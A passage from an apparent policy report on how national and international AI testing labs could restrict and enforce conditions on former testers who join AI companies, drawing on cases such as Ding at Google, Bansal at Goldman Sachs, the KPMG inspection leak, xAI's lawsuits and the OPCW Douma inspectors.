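| She must ask the lab before she changes roles at A. | 1 November | The lab assessed only the job she described. |

The decision also states that Ruth's general confidentiality duty continues, and that none of the conditions prevents her from reporting a serious danger through the channels in her agreement or from sending the lab technical information in writing. She can ask a senior official who took no part in the decision to review it.

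The lab says it did not impose a waiting period because Ruth's main task at A does not require anything she learned from B, and because the conditions cover the few subjects where B's secrets could help A. If A had hired her to lead its research on training refusals, subject limits would have left her almost nothing to do, so the lab would have made her wait until 1 November on full pay.

Ruth receives the full decision and a list of the codenames of barred files. A receives only the conditions it needs to manage her work, without the reasons or the files. A's copy omits the condition on the safeguard because it would reveal that B has an unrepaired weakness.

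A must confirm in writing before 1 April that it will follow the conditions, and name a manager who will assign Ruth's work accordingly. If A refuses, the approval does not take effect, and the lab has to decide whether to keep paying her while she waits. If B launches its model in April as planned, the lab tells Ruth and A that the first condition has ended.

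## Enforcing the rules in national courts

Suppose that in July, three months after Ruth joins A, company B hears that she has been advising A on how to train refusals, which her conditions forbid until November. Ruth or A will face consequences only if somebody detects the breach, proves it, and has the power to punish it. Heavy penalties in the agreement won't help B if nobody finds out what Ruth said, and if the lab can only complain, even good evidence won't help much.

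Enforcement depends heavily on whether the former employee took files or is working from memory. Nearly all of the best-documented cases involve copied documents, because investigators can reconstruct those cases.

### An engineer who copied files

Linwei Ding worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google logged file transfers, limited these files to staff who needed them and ran software to detect suspicious activity. Google missed the uploads at the time, partly because he copied the files in a way that avoided alerts.

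In December 2023 Google noticed some newer uploads that Ding had made while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the earlier files or the two Chinese start-ups he was involved with. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of one of the start-ups. Google then searched his full network history for the first time and found the uploads from the year before.

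The logs let Google trace copying that had begun 19 months earlier, but only once somebody had a reason to read them. A public lab should therefore search the whole transfer history of anyone who leaves with sensitive knowledge, whether or not it suspects them. A signed statement that no copies remain can't replace the search, though a false statement is useful evidence later.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. His lawyer had argued that he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported. That defense failed on the theft counts because a person can commit that crime by taking a secret with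 the necessary intent, even if it never reaches a product.

The espionage counts also required proof that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned them on 20 August because prosecutors had not shown this. He wrote that the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

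Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reported that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing.

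The court imposed the sentence two and a half years after the first indictment. After that long, most of the secrets on a list like Ruth's would be worthless, so a prosecution might deter the next person but would do little to help B.

### Why memory leaves so little evidence

If Ding had read the same documents carefully without copying them, Google would have had no uploads to find. US trade secret law can protect a secret that someone has memorized, but the owner still has to show that the person disclosed or used it.

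The lab's logs can't show this in Ruth's case because they only record what she read, and she made her remark to A's training team on A's premises. Meeting notes or an AI assistant's transcript may have captured it, but only A can search those records and it has little reason to. B could demand them in a lawsuit if it already had enough evidence to persuade a judge to let the suit go ahead. Otherwise, B depends on one of Ruth's new colleagues reporting her.

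A ban on contacting the lab is much easier to police. If Ruth phones her old deputy to plead for A, the lab's own staff witness the breach and can end the call.

### The bank examiner at Goldman Sachs

Rohit Bansal spent seven years at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and joined Goldman Sachs in July 2014. Two months earlier, the New York Fed's ethics office had given him a notice of post-employment restriction, which he signed. The notice, which WealthBriefing quotes, barred him until 1 February 2015 from knowingly accepting pay "as an employee, officer, director, or consultant" from a particular bank he had supervised.

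The notice allowed him to join Goldman Sachs but barred him from working on the other bank's business if that bank was a Goldman client. He gave Goldman Sachs the notice, but the New York Department of Financial Services found that the firm assigned him to the client anyway, according to the Inquirer's *Goldman Sachs fined $50 million in ‘revolving-door’ case*.

Bansal also received confidential documents about the client by email from Jason Gross, a former colleague who was still at the New York Fed. Bansal forwarded them to people at Goldman Sachs, sometimes warning that they were highly confidential, and some of those people used the information to advise the client on an examination by its regulators. In a statement reproduced in ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Fined $36M for Using Secret Fed Data to Score Deals* (2016), Goldman Sachs said it had told regulators as soon as it discovered what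 Bansal had done.

The emails made the case easy to prove. Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty in November 2015 to misdemeanour theft, which carried up to a year in prison. A judge later gave Bansal two years' probation. The Federal Reserve Board (2015) permanently barred him from banking. The SEC, the US markets regulator, then barred him from working with brokers or investment advisers, according to BloombergQuint's *Former Goldman Sachs Banker Barred From Industry Over Fed Leak*.

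Losing the right to work in finance was probably worse than probation for someone who had built a career in it. No authority can bar AI researchers from their field in this way, because they don't need a licence. Even if a public lab proved that Ruth had broken all her conditions, she could still work for any AI company that wanted her.

The company paid far more than the individuals did. Goldman Sachs paid $50 million to the New York regulator and admitted that it had failed to supervise Bansal. For three years it also had to turn down new consulting work that required the regulator's permission to see confidential information, Courthouse News reported. In August 2016 the Federal Reserve imposed a separate $36 million penalty. The Fed alleged that a more senior Goldman banker had sought confidential information from Bansal while Bansal was still at the New York Fed and interviewing for the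 job, according to American Banker's *Fed hits Goldman with $36M penalty over supervisory leak*.

The written notice didn't keep Bansal away from the client, but it made it hard for Goldman Sachs to claim it didn't know about the restriction. A lab that sends Ruth's conditions to A should likewise expect that the notice won't keep her away from restricted work unless the person who assigns her work has read the conditions.

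### The inspection lists at KPMG

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit US public companies. It checks a sample of each firm's audits, and a firm that knew the selection in advance could tidy up only those audits. KPMG, one of the largest firms, had been doing badly in its inspections.

Brian Sweet left the PCAOB for KPMG in 2015. According to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, he told his new supervisors that he had taken confidential material, and revealed which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. The Department of Justice's *Former KPMG Executive Sentenced* adds that he handed over the full list after David Middendorf, who ran the KPMG department responsible for audit quality, asked for it.

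Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspections leader, hoped to follow Sweet to KPMG and had recused herself from matters involving the firm. She still retrieved notes from the PCAOB for him, according to SEC Actions' *KPMG Partner, PCAOB Official Guilty Stealing Board Inspection Schedules*. The SEC alleged that after she moved, a third PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, gave her the 2016 inspection plans, and gave her the 2017 plans while seeking a job at KPMG himself. After KPMG got the 2016 list, its staff revised the working papers of audits they had already finished.

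Holder was recused from inspections of KPMG but could still access the notes, so recused staff also need to lose their access.

KPMG reported the leak to its regulators in 2017, after somebody inside the firm raised it. The hiring company was the first to find out, as at Goldman Sachs. Public labs are likely to depend on such reports too, which is a reason to reduce the penalty for a company that reports quickly.

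In March 2019 a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of fraud, and a judge later sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison, according to Treasury & Risk's *Ex-KPMG Partner Gets a Year and a Day in Prison* (2019). That June KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million. The settlement also covered cheating by employees on internal training exams. The firm never pleaded guilty to a crime.

The convictions did not last. Wire fraud, the central offence, requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and prosecutors had argued that the PCAOB's confidential plans were its property. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held in *United States v. Blaszczak*, a case about leaks of a health agency's planned regulations, that advance knowledge of an agency's decisions and their timing is not government property.

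Prosecutors then conceded that the same reasoning defeated their case against Middendorf and Wada. In a motion quoted in Law360's *2nd Circ. Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex-KPMG Exec*, they wrote that the PCAOB's information had value only in the "exercise of regulatory power". King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) explains that the appeals court sent the case back for dismissal in December 2023. In February 2024 Law360's *USA v. Middendorf et al* reported that a judge had vacated convictions and guilty pleas in the case. KPMG's settlement with the SEC was separate and remained in place.

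### Is an evaluation finding property?

No court seems to have decided whether an AI lab's unpublished findings are property, and the answer may differ between items on Ruth's list.

The lab's hidden test questions, and its plans for when to use them, are much like the PCAOB's inspection list. They are valuable to A, which could use them to prepare for the test, and to the lab, which needs them to test A honestly. A New York court could well decide that a former tester who passed them on had not taken anything that counts as property under the fraud laws.

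B's training methods are a much easier case for a prosecutor. They belong to a private company that makes money from them, and the US Supreme Court has treated a company's confidential business information as property since 1987.

Findings about B's model fall between these two. A capability score describes a commercial product, and B's rivals or investors might pay to see it, but the lab produced it for a public purpose. CAISI could argue that *Blaszczak* doesn't apply because CAISI has no regulatory power. That argument is untested, and the European AI Office could not make it in a US case about its own files, because it does regulate.

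Who owns the finding would probably matter in a prosecution. If the access agreement makes it B's confidential information, as OpenAI's published terms do, a prosecutor can argue that the leaker took something from B. Prosecution may be harder if the lab insists on owning its findings so that it can publish them freely. But few leaks will ever lead to a criminal trial, so giving up publication to make prosecution easier would be a mistake. The agreement could instead let the lab publish while stating that unpublished results remain B's confidential information.

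*Blaszczak* binds only the federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and most AI companies are in California. But someone drafting a rule today cannot know where a case will arise. A signed confidentiality duty is more dependable, because the lab can show that Ruth broke her promise without showing that the information was property. However, a public lab that sells nothing would struggle to prove a financial loss, so it should ask the court for an order to stop the breach.

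### xAI's suits over departing engineers

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI accused him of uploading its entire source code to a personal account. Its *Complaint* (2025) alleged breach of his confidentiality agreement, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful access to computer data, and fraud.

Within days of the suit, a judge temporarily barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information, and OpenAI withdrew its offer, according to *XAI V. OpenAI* (Tishler, 2026). Li was also facing a criminal investigation, and he later invoked his right against self-incrimination when asked in the civil case whether he had shared xAI's secrets with OpenAI. A criminal investigation can therefore make it harder for the owner of a secret to find out who received it.

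xAI sued OpenAI too, in September 2025. Eight of its engineers and executives had left that summer, nearly all of them for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. xAI had described what its former staff did before they moved, she found, but not what OpenAI did. Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes her conclusion that "mere possession of trade secrets" is not misappropriation.

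xAI tried again, with more detail about Li's recruitment. It alleged that OpenAI had asked him to give a presentation on a past project, that he talked about how xAI trained its Grok 4 model, and that the first slide carried the words "confidential material". On 15 June Lin dismissed this version as well and did not allow another. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, she reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their work, and that doing so doesn't amount to encouraging them to reveal secrets. The label didn't prove much either. Li might never have shown the slide, and his interviewers could have thought that it referred to his promise to keep the job talks private.

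Lin added that xAI would have lost even if OpenAI's interviewers had recognised the secrets. A company is liable under the Defend Trade Secrets Act only if it acquires, discloses or uses a secret, and she read "acquire" as requiring some active step beyond hearing it.

These rulings concern what xAI alleged, so they don't establish what Li told OpenAI. OpenAI denies that it improperly encouraged xAI's staff to leave. But the rulings would make it very hard for B to sue A over Ruth. If Ruth volunteered B's secret in a meeting, B would have to show that A then used it, and that A knew or had reason to know she was breaking a duty.

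Even when files were stolen, it is hard to prove that anyone used them. In Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, trade secrets lawyer Sarah Tishler points out that even developers can't fully explain how their models work. An outsider therefore has little hope of tracing a capability back to a particular document. Courts have accepted indirect evidence in other industries. In a case about self-driving cars, WeRide's expert testified that a rival founded by WeRide's former chief executive could not have developed its driving features independently in the ten weeks after another employee left WeRide. The rival had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide had. A judge found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary order against the rival.

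AI companies release new capabilities so often that a sudden improvement is weak evidence of theft, and Ruth's advice to skip an experiment would not even cause a sudden improvement.

### The inevitable disclosure argument

Some US courts have let employers avoid having to prove a leak by arguing that disclosure is inevitable. The former employer argues that the new job is so similar to the old one that even an honest person couldn't do it without drawing on the old employer's secrets, and asks the court to bar the person from the job before anything has leaked.

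In the best-known example, *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept Redmond, a former PepsiCo manager, out of a similar job at Quaker for about five months. Redmond knew PepsiCo's plans for sports drinks. He had not stolen documents, but he had not been fully candid with PepsiCo about his own plans, and this counted against him.

The argument fits a tester's knowledge better than any other in trade secret law, because it doesn't depend on copying. If A had hired Ruth to lead its research on training refusals, B could say that she would compare every idea with what she had read in B's files, perhaps without noticing.

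But an order of this kind works like an employer ban imposed without the employee's agreement and without compensation. California's courts reject the doctrine for this reason. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a court reasoned that it would turn an ordinary confidentiality agreement into a non-compete clause, which the state does not allow. The Defend Trade Secrets Act's limits on job restrictions also weigh against such orders.

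The order against Li was different because xAI had accused him of copying particular files, and because the order would last only until xAI confirmed their deletion. California's position therefore leaves B with a remedy if Ruth takes documents, but almost none if she takes only what she remembers. Since A is likely to be in California, a public lab shouldn't count on this argument. It should put any subject limits in Ruth's agreement before she sees the secrets, and keep them narrow enough that a court would not treat them as a non-compete.

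### What happens to British officials who break the rules

Eric Pickles, a former chair of ACOBA, told MPs in June 2025 that the committee was "dead in the water, next to useless, utterly pointless" (Markson, 2025, *Revolving-doors shakeup*). ACOBA could advise people and publicise breaches, but it could not fine anybody or stop them from starting a job.

The government abolished it that October and created a financial sanction for ministers only. A former minister who seriously breaches the rules will be asked to repay any severance payment. Severance is three months of a minister's salary, which is small next to what an AI company pays, and a former minister who received none has nothing to repay.

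The reforms contained no equivalent sanction for officials. Isabel Doverty, ACOBA's final chair, welcomed the sanction for ministers but said there had to be consequences for all applicants (Markson, 2025, *The end of Acoba*). She also complained that busy departments were slow to supply the information her committee needed. ACOBA handled more than 370 cases in 2024–25, its largest caseload ever, and a body struggling to process applications is unlikely to have much time to check what people do afterwards.

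If a tester left the AI Security Institute and broke her conditions, her old department could no longer discipline her. It could sue her for breach of contract or confidence, but that is slow and would draw attention to the secret. She could be prosecuted only if what she revealed fell within one of the narrow fields that the secrecy laws cover. Bad publicity, which was the main means of enforcement for the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), might worry a former permanent secretary, but it would matter less to a tester whose conditions the government never published.

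The rules still have some effect, because many people obey rules that nobody enforces, and A may not want a quarrel with the British government. They are least effective against someone who is willing to be dishonest and whose new employer doesn't mind.

A lab could create a modest sanction by holding back some money. If it pays Ruth during a waiting period, for example, it could keep the last month's pay until the period ends and she confirms in writing that she has complied. OpenAI's old exit agreements show how an employer can abuse this power, so the lab should be able to withhold the payment only for a proven breach of a listed condition, never for criticism, and someone outside the lab should decide. A month's pay of £10,000 would not stop someone with a million-dollar offer, but it would give the lab a reason to ask whether she had complied, and a false answer would be misconduct that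 A might care about.

### Duties on the hiring company

Regulators got $86 million from Goldman Sachs and $50 million from KPMG, while Bansal received probation and the KPMG convictions were thrown out. The hiring company has more money than the researcher, controls what work she does, and holds most of the evidence. A public lab that wants its conditions to matter should therefore bind the company as well as the researcher.

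A good place to do this is the agreement under which A lets the lab test its models. The lab and A sign it before either knows who will leave. A has a reason to accept its terms because it would want the same protection when one of its own testers joins B. Each of these terms would address a problem from an earlier case.

| Term in the access agreement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| A will not ask lab staff about its rivals' non-public information, including in job interviews. | The Federal Reserve alleged that a Goldman Sachs banker sought secrets from Bansal during his job talks. |
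| A will name a manager who has read the person's conditions and must approve each assignment. | Goldman Sachs had Bansal's notice but assigned him to the forbidden client. |
| If a rival's secret reaches A, A will isolate it and tell the lab within a few days. | Bansal's colleagues used the documents that he forwarded. |
| A will keep its development records on the restricted subjects, and let an independent reviewer read them if the lab suspects a breach. | xAI could not show what happened inside OpenAI. |
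| A will pay an agreed sum for a serious breach. | A lab that is not a regulator cannot fine anyone. |

The interview term needs a matching one for staff. A candidate who wants to impress will present her most interesting project, which for a tester may be work on a competitor's unreleased model. The lab should tell Ruth to clear any presentation with it first or to talk only about published work.

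Written notice has legal value even if A ignores it. xAI lost partly because it could not show that OpenAI knew or should have known that Li was revealing trade secrets. If the lab has told A in writing that Ruth may not advise on training refusals until November, A will find it much harder to claim it didn't know. The notice can do this without describing B's method.

A can easily keep a promise to separate Ruth from the restricted work when it has plenty of other work for her. The promise is less reliable in a small company where everybody attends the same meetings, and it gives no protection if the managers want the secret. According to prosecutors, Middendorf asked for the inspection list himself. Written assurances from someone in that position would have been worthless, and only the risk of a penalty might have changed his mind.

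The development records could also protect A. If A decided in February, before Ruth arrived, not to pursue a training method, a dated note of that decision would clear them both. The reviewer should work for neither company and should tell the lab only whether the condition was broken, so that B doesn't learn A's plans from the investigation.

Penalties are the weakest part of this for the British and American labs. Goldman Sachs and KPMG had to answer to regulators that could fine them and restrict their business, while the AI Security Institute and CAISI depend on companies' cooperation. If the labs demanded large agreed payments, a company might refuse to sign. The labs could still publish a finding that A broke its word, or give B the evidence it needs to sue. They should be cautious about suspending tests of A's models, because the public would lose a safety check and A might not mind.

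The European Commission can fine AI companies for breaking their obligations under the AI Act. The Act contains no specific duty about hiring the Commission's former testers, so legislators would have to add one.

Governments can also impose sanctions if the new employer is abroad. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned the company Ding had founded and four entities connected with its investor, MiraclePlus, which runs a start-up programme in Beijing. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reported that the measures bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds. A public lab can't impose sanctions itself, and a government is unlikely to use them over a capability score.

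### Making the company bear the cost of a hire

US audit law lets auditors take jobs with companies they have audited, but restricts the accounting firms they leave. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, a firm may not audit a public company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another top financial officer worked for that firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. A company that hires its own auditor as finance chief too soon has to find a new accounting firm, which is expensive and disruptive, so companies generally wait.

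This rule avoids most problems of detection and proof, because the names of a public company's senior officers are public and nobody has to show what the new finance chief said to anyone. A breach also has a consequence that doesn't depend on suing an individual.

But a public AI lab can't simply copy this rule. A listed company must have an audit, so losing its auditor does it real harm. In Britain and the United States, AI companies can choose whether to have a public lab test their models. If hiring Ruth barred the lab from testing A's models for a year, A could hire her to avoid scrutiny. The same rule would be even worse in the EU, where a provider could stop its regulator from acting by hiring one of its staff.

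A lab could discourage such a hire without cancelling the test. For example, if A gives a senior job to someone who led the testing of its models in the past year, the lab could mention the hire in its published report and have a partner lab in another country repeat the most important tests at A's expense. Like the audit rule, this would apply only to a few senior people and would deal with favours, not B's secrets.

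### When a no-hire agreement breaks competition law

B might prefer a simpler promise from every company that works with the lab not to hire its testers for a year. Competition authorities would look closely at that. Employers that hire from the same pool compete for workers even if they sell different things, and an agreement not to hire one another's staff can hold down pay just as price-fixing raises prices.

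In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other technology companies over agreements not to approach one another's employees. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a total of €329 million for a cartel that included a promise not to poach each other's staff.

US law distinguishes between a bare agreement not to hire and one that is reasonably necessary to a genuine collaboration. The Justice Department may prosecute a bare agreement as a crime. There is a good argument that a narrow term in a testing agreement is reasonably necessary to the collaboration. For instance, a developer could promise not to recruit the testers working on its model until they have finished their report. That protects the report, covers a handful of people and ends on a known date. A promise never to hire anyone from the lab would be much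 harder to defend, because most of the lab's staff will have seen nothing that justifies it.

The greatest danger is an agreement among the AI companies. If several of them set the terms together, they would be dividing up the market for people with rare skills, and a safety purpose might not excuse them. The same could be true if the lab passed messages between them until they all accepted the same ban. The lab should write its own terms, offer them to each company separately and take legal advice before including any limit on hiring.

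The lab can usually avoid the issue by regulating what A does with Ruth after hiring her. If A promises to keep her off a few subjects until November, it can still compete for her and she can still accept. If the lab agrees a hiring limit with A, it should tell its staff before they join, since the limit would restrict their careers even though they never signed it.

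## Enforcing the rules when the employer is an international organisation

Suppose Ruth's lab belonged to an international organisation in Geneva instead of a government. She has still joined A, and B still hears in July that she is advising A on training refusals. A national lab could sue her in its own country's courts and ask that country's prosecutors to look at the case. An international lab has no country, and much of the law that normally governs employers and staff doesn't apply to it.

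### Why a former employee is hard to reach

An international civil servant works under the organisation's staff regulations, a form of internal law that its governing body adopts, its head applies and an administrative tribunal interprets. If Ruth breaks a condition in her agreement, she breaks the organisation's rules, but she commits a crime in Switzerland or elsewhere only if a national law covers the same conduct.

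The organisation has no police and usually no criminal court, so it can't search Ruth's home or force her to give evidence. It could discipline her while she worked there. In the UN, disciplinary measures range from a written censure to dismissal, and include fines and demotion. Most of these can't be applied to Ruth now that she has left.

Managers may lose interest when a staff member leaves. The EBRD Administrative Tribunal (2026), which hears staff cases at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, quoted a note saying that the bank had taken no managerial action on a workplace complaint against a line manager because this seemed "a moot point since she was leaving the Bank". A lab that reasoned this way about a leak would lose its few remaining sanctions, because each requires a finding of wrongdoing.

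### Immunity for official acts

The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects UN officials from legal proceedings over what they say, write or do in their official capacity. Other organisations have similar treaties. The immunity exists for the organisation's benefit and generally continues to cover official acts after the person has left.

Ruth would therefore be immune if A sued her over a critical report she wrote at the lab, but not if she were sued over the advice she gave A's training team in July, because she was no longer doing the lab's work. Copying B's files for herself while she was still employed shouldn't count as an official act either, but a court might ask for the organisation's view before going ahead.

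In the 1990s, several companies and others sued Param Cumaraswamy, a UN expert on the independence of judges, for defamation in Malaysia over a magazine interview. The International Court of Justice advised in 1999 that he was immune because he had spoken in the course of his mission. It added that national courts must accept the UN Secretary-General's finding on immunity unless they have the most compelling reasons not to. An AI company could try a similar lawsuit over a bad test result, so a lab has good reason to want this protection for its testers.

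The UN Secretary-General can waive an official's immunity, and must do so when the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may waive immunity for serious breaches. In both cases, the person who decides leads an organisation that a trial might embarrass. Even if a former staff member has no immunity, prosecutors would need the lab's access records and testimony from former colleagues, and the organisation can usually withhold both.

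Immunity also protects the organisation. If the lab's carelessness let Ruth leave with B's training records, B generally couldn't sue the lab in a national court. Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable when its staff breach confidentiality. B would have to accept this risk before sharing anything with an international lab, and might share less as a result.

The organisation can sue Ruth, since it has the legal capacity to bring a case, but it would then have to accept the court's authority over that dispute. Ruth could ask for the lab's documents to defend herself, and some of them might contain the secrets the lab was trying to protect.

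### Tribunals that only staff can use

International civil servants usually can't take employment disputes to national courts, so organisations give them access to administrative tribunals. The UN has a Dispute Tribunal and an Appeals Tribunal. The Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) hears cases brought by staff of the ILO and dozens of other bodies, including the OPCW, the IAEA and the World Health Organization.

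A lab needs such a tribunal partly to keep its immunity. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), two people who had worked at the European Space Agency complained that German courts had refused to hear their case. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, but it gave significant weight to whether they had another reasonable way to protect their rights. European courts might be less willing to respect the immunity of an international lab that offered no alternative.

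People can still use these tribunals after they leave. For example, the United Nations Appeals Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2025-UNAT-1566* (2025) concerned a case that a former employee of the UN staff pension fund brought against the Secretary-General. Ruth can challenge whatever the organisation does to her, and the judges can cancel the decision and award her money, but the organisation can't use the tribunal to bring a claim against her.

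International administrative tribunals will hear staff complaints even when the organisation objects. José Bustani, the first director-general of the OPCW, complained to the ILO Administrative Tribunal after member states removed him in 2002. The OPCW disputed the tribunal's competence to hear the case, but *Judgment No. 2232* set the dismissal aside and awarded him damages.

### The sanctions that remain

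An international lab can still take some steps against Ruth, provided its staff rules allow them.

| Sanction | What it could do to Ruth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A note on her personnel file | Damage her chances at other international organisations | A may never see it, or care |
| A bar on rehiring her | Stop her returning to the lab | She may not want to return |
| Withholding final payments | Cost her whatever the lab still owes | It works only before the lab has paid |
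| Recovering losses | Make her repay money the lab lost | The commercial loss is mostly B's |
| Referral to national authorities | Lead to a prosecution | Some country must treat her conduct as a crime |

The first two matter most to people who want a career in international service. Ruth has just moved to a better-paid industry, so she is unlikely to be one of them. The same two can also create new legal problems. A former employee brought a case to the World Bank Administrative Tribunal, which described how security staff had told a country manager in Liberia that the former employee was on a "Do Not Admit list due to misconduct". The message passed through several offices, and nobody marked it confidential. A lab that keeps such a list should limit who can read it and tell the people on it why they were added.

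Withholding money is more useful, but the lab has to finish searching Ruth's file transfers before it releases her last payments. The UN can also require staff to repay financial losses they caused through wilful, reckless or grossly negligent misconduct. If Ruth sold the hidden test questions, this would cover the cost of replacing them but not B's lost lead over A.

Since 2007 the UN General Assembly has asked the Secretary-General to refer credible allegations of crime by UN officials to their home countries. If Ruth took B's source code, her home country could probably prosecute her for theft of trade secrets. But if she told A that B had abandoned a research idea, her home country would probably not act on the referral.

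### What the EU can do with a pension

The EU is unusual among international organisations because its disciplinary rules expressly cover former staff. The European Ombudsman explains that the process starts with an administrative investigation, in which the person learns of the allegations and can respond. Sanctions for breaking the rules on new jobs range from a warning to, in certain cases, the loss of pension rights.

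EU agencies told the Ombudsman that if they suspected a breach, they would first contact the former employee and the new employer. They might then open an inquiry, taking the person's seniority into account. Only the most serious cases could lead to discipline. The agencies were describing what they would do, so their answers are weak evidence of how often anyone has lost money.

The EU has threatened someone as senior as a European commissioner with the loss of his pension. In 1999 Martin Bangemann, the commissioner responsible for telecommunications, announced that he was joining the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica. Member states asked the Court of Justice to take away his pension rights, but dropped the case after he agreed to delay the move. Bangemann was in his sixties and had served as a commissioner for a decade, so the loss would have been large and he would have felt it soon.

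EU staff normally need ten years of service to qualify for a retirement pension, but the AI Office's new contract staff, including testers, can stay for at most six. Most of them would therefore transfer the value of their pension rights to another scheme when they leave, and the EU would have no pension to reduce.

Even after ten years of service, the threat of losing part of a pension might not be much of a deterrent. EU pensions build up at 1.8% of final basic salary for each year of service, so a tester who left on €70,000 after ten years would have earned a pension of €12,600 a year, payable from her mid-sixties. If the EU withheld a third of that for five years, she would lose €21,000, roughly a week's pay for someone earning $1 million a year at an AI company, and the loss might come three decades after the breach.

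The Ombudsman notes that most employees of EU agencies are not permanent officials. The pension sanction therefore suits a permanent career, which many of the people it covers don't have. A repayable bonus at the end of a short contract would affect them more. However, the EU would have to create one, and recruits might reasonably see it as part of their pay.

The EU's power to stop former staff from taking a job is more valuable than its power to punish them. Szántó (2025), in *Integrity at Risk*, criticises the EU's monitoring and sanctions but gives an example of a refusal that worked. Vazil Hudák, a vice-president of the European Investment Bank, had played a significant role in approving a €200 million loan to expand Budapest's airport. He left in October 2019, and the airport company appointed him to its board in January 2020, during his 12-month cooling-off period. The bank's ethics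 committee did not allow him to join.

Everyone could see which board Hudák was joining. If the AI Office instead let Ruth join A but barred her from working on certain subjects, it would have to rely on the sanctions that hardly affect her.

### The OPCW and its two former inspectors

In April 2018 the OPCW sent a team to Syria to investigate an alleged chemical attack in Douma. The final report, published on 1 March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, likely chlorine, as a weapon. Two inspectors, Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan, accused the organisation of leaving out evidence against this finding. The dispute led to a confidentiality case against former staff.

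In May 2019 an outside group critical of the official account published Henderson's engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found in Douma. The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, opened an investigation in July. The *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) accused both men of "deliberate and premeditated breaches" without naming them.

Most of the allegations against Henderson concerned his time as an employee. According to the report, he had recruited university professors to help with the assessment after his team leader told him not to contact outsiders. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but investigators found documents on it that carried the OPCW's highest classification. He also sent drafts through a personal Gmail account and showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who did not need to see it.

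Whelan's contract had ended in August 2018. The OPCW alleged that he kept discussing highly classified information about Douma with its staff, some of whom had no need to know it. Both men had signed secrecy agreements that continued after they left. The organisation described these agreements as banning use as well as disclosure.

The investigators interviewed 29 people and examined email records, but could not establish who had given the assessment to the website. The OPCW said that Henderson and Whelan had a duty to cooperate but refused, and it had no way to compel them. It offered to pay for each of them to come to its headquarters and read the draft report. Henderson did not answer, and Whelan set conditions that the OPCW rejected.

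The OPCW's main remaining means of enforcement were its own findings and a ban on returning. Whelan (2026) writes that the organisation sanctioned him and barred him for life from returning. Henderson had been suspended and escorted out shortly before his contract ended, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), a critical account of the inspectors' supporters. The OPCW could no longer suspend Whelan, who had been gone for months.

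Whelan argued in his defence that he was trying to raise concerns with the person in charge. He wrote to Arias in March and April 2019 because, he says, he feared that Arias did not know what had happened during the investigation. He offered to fly to the Netherlands for a meeting. Arias replied in June, reminding Whelan of his secrecy agreement. In August Whelan emailed two former colleagues asking for their support. He later learned from papers the OPCW gave the tribunal that a senior aide had told them not to engage with him.

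The two letters to Arias became part of the case against Whelan. Maté (2026), a journalist who supports the inspectors, quotes the OPCW's complaint that the letters contained highly classified information from toxicology experts. Henderson made a similar defence in written testimony to the UN. In the Ron Paul Institute's sympathetic article on that testimony, *New leaks shatter OPCW’s attacks on Douma whistleblowers*, his main objection is that the inquiry did not address the claim that managers had kept critical evidence out of the published reports.

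Arias rejected this defence. He told member states that the two men "are not whistleblowers" and could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. The OPCW also argued that the men had incomplete information, because the team did most of its analysis in the seven months after their involvement ended. It added that Whelan had agreed in writing to the interim report.

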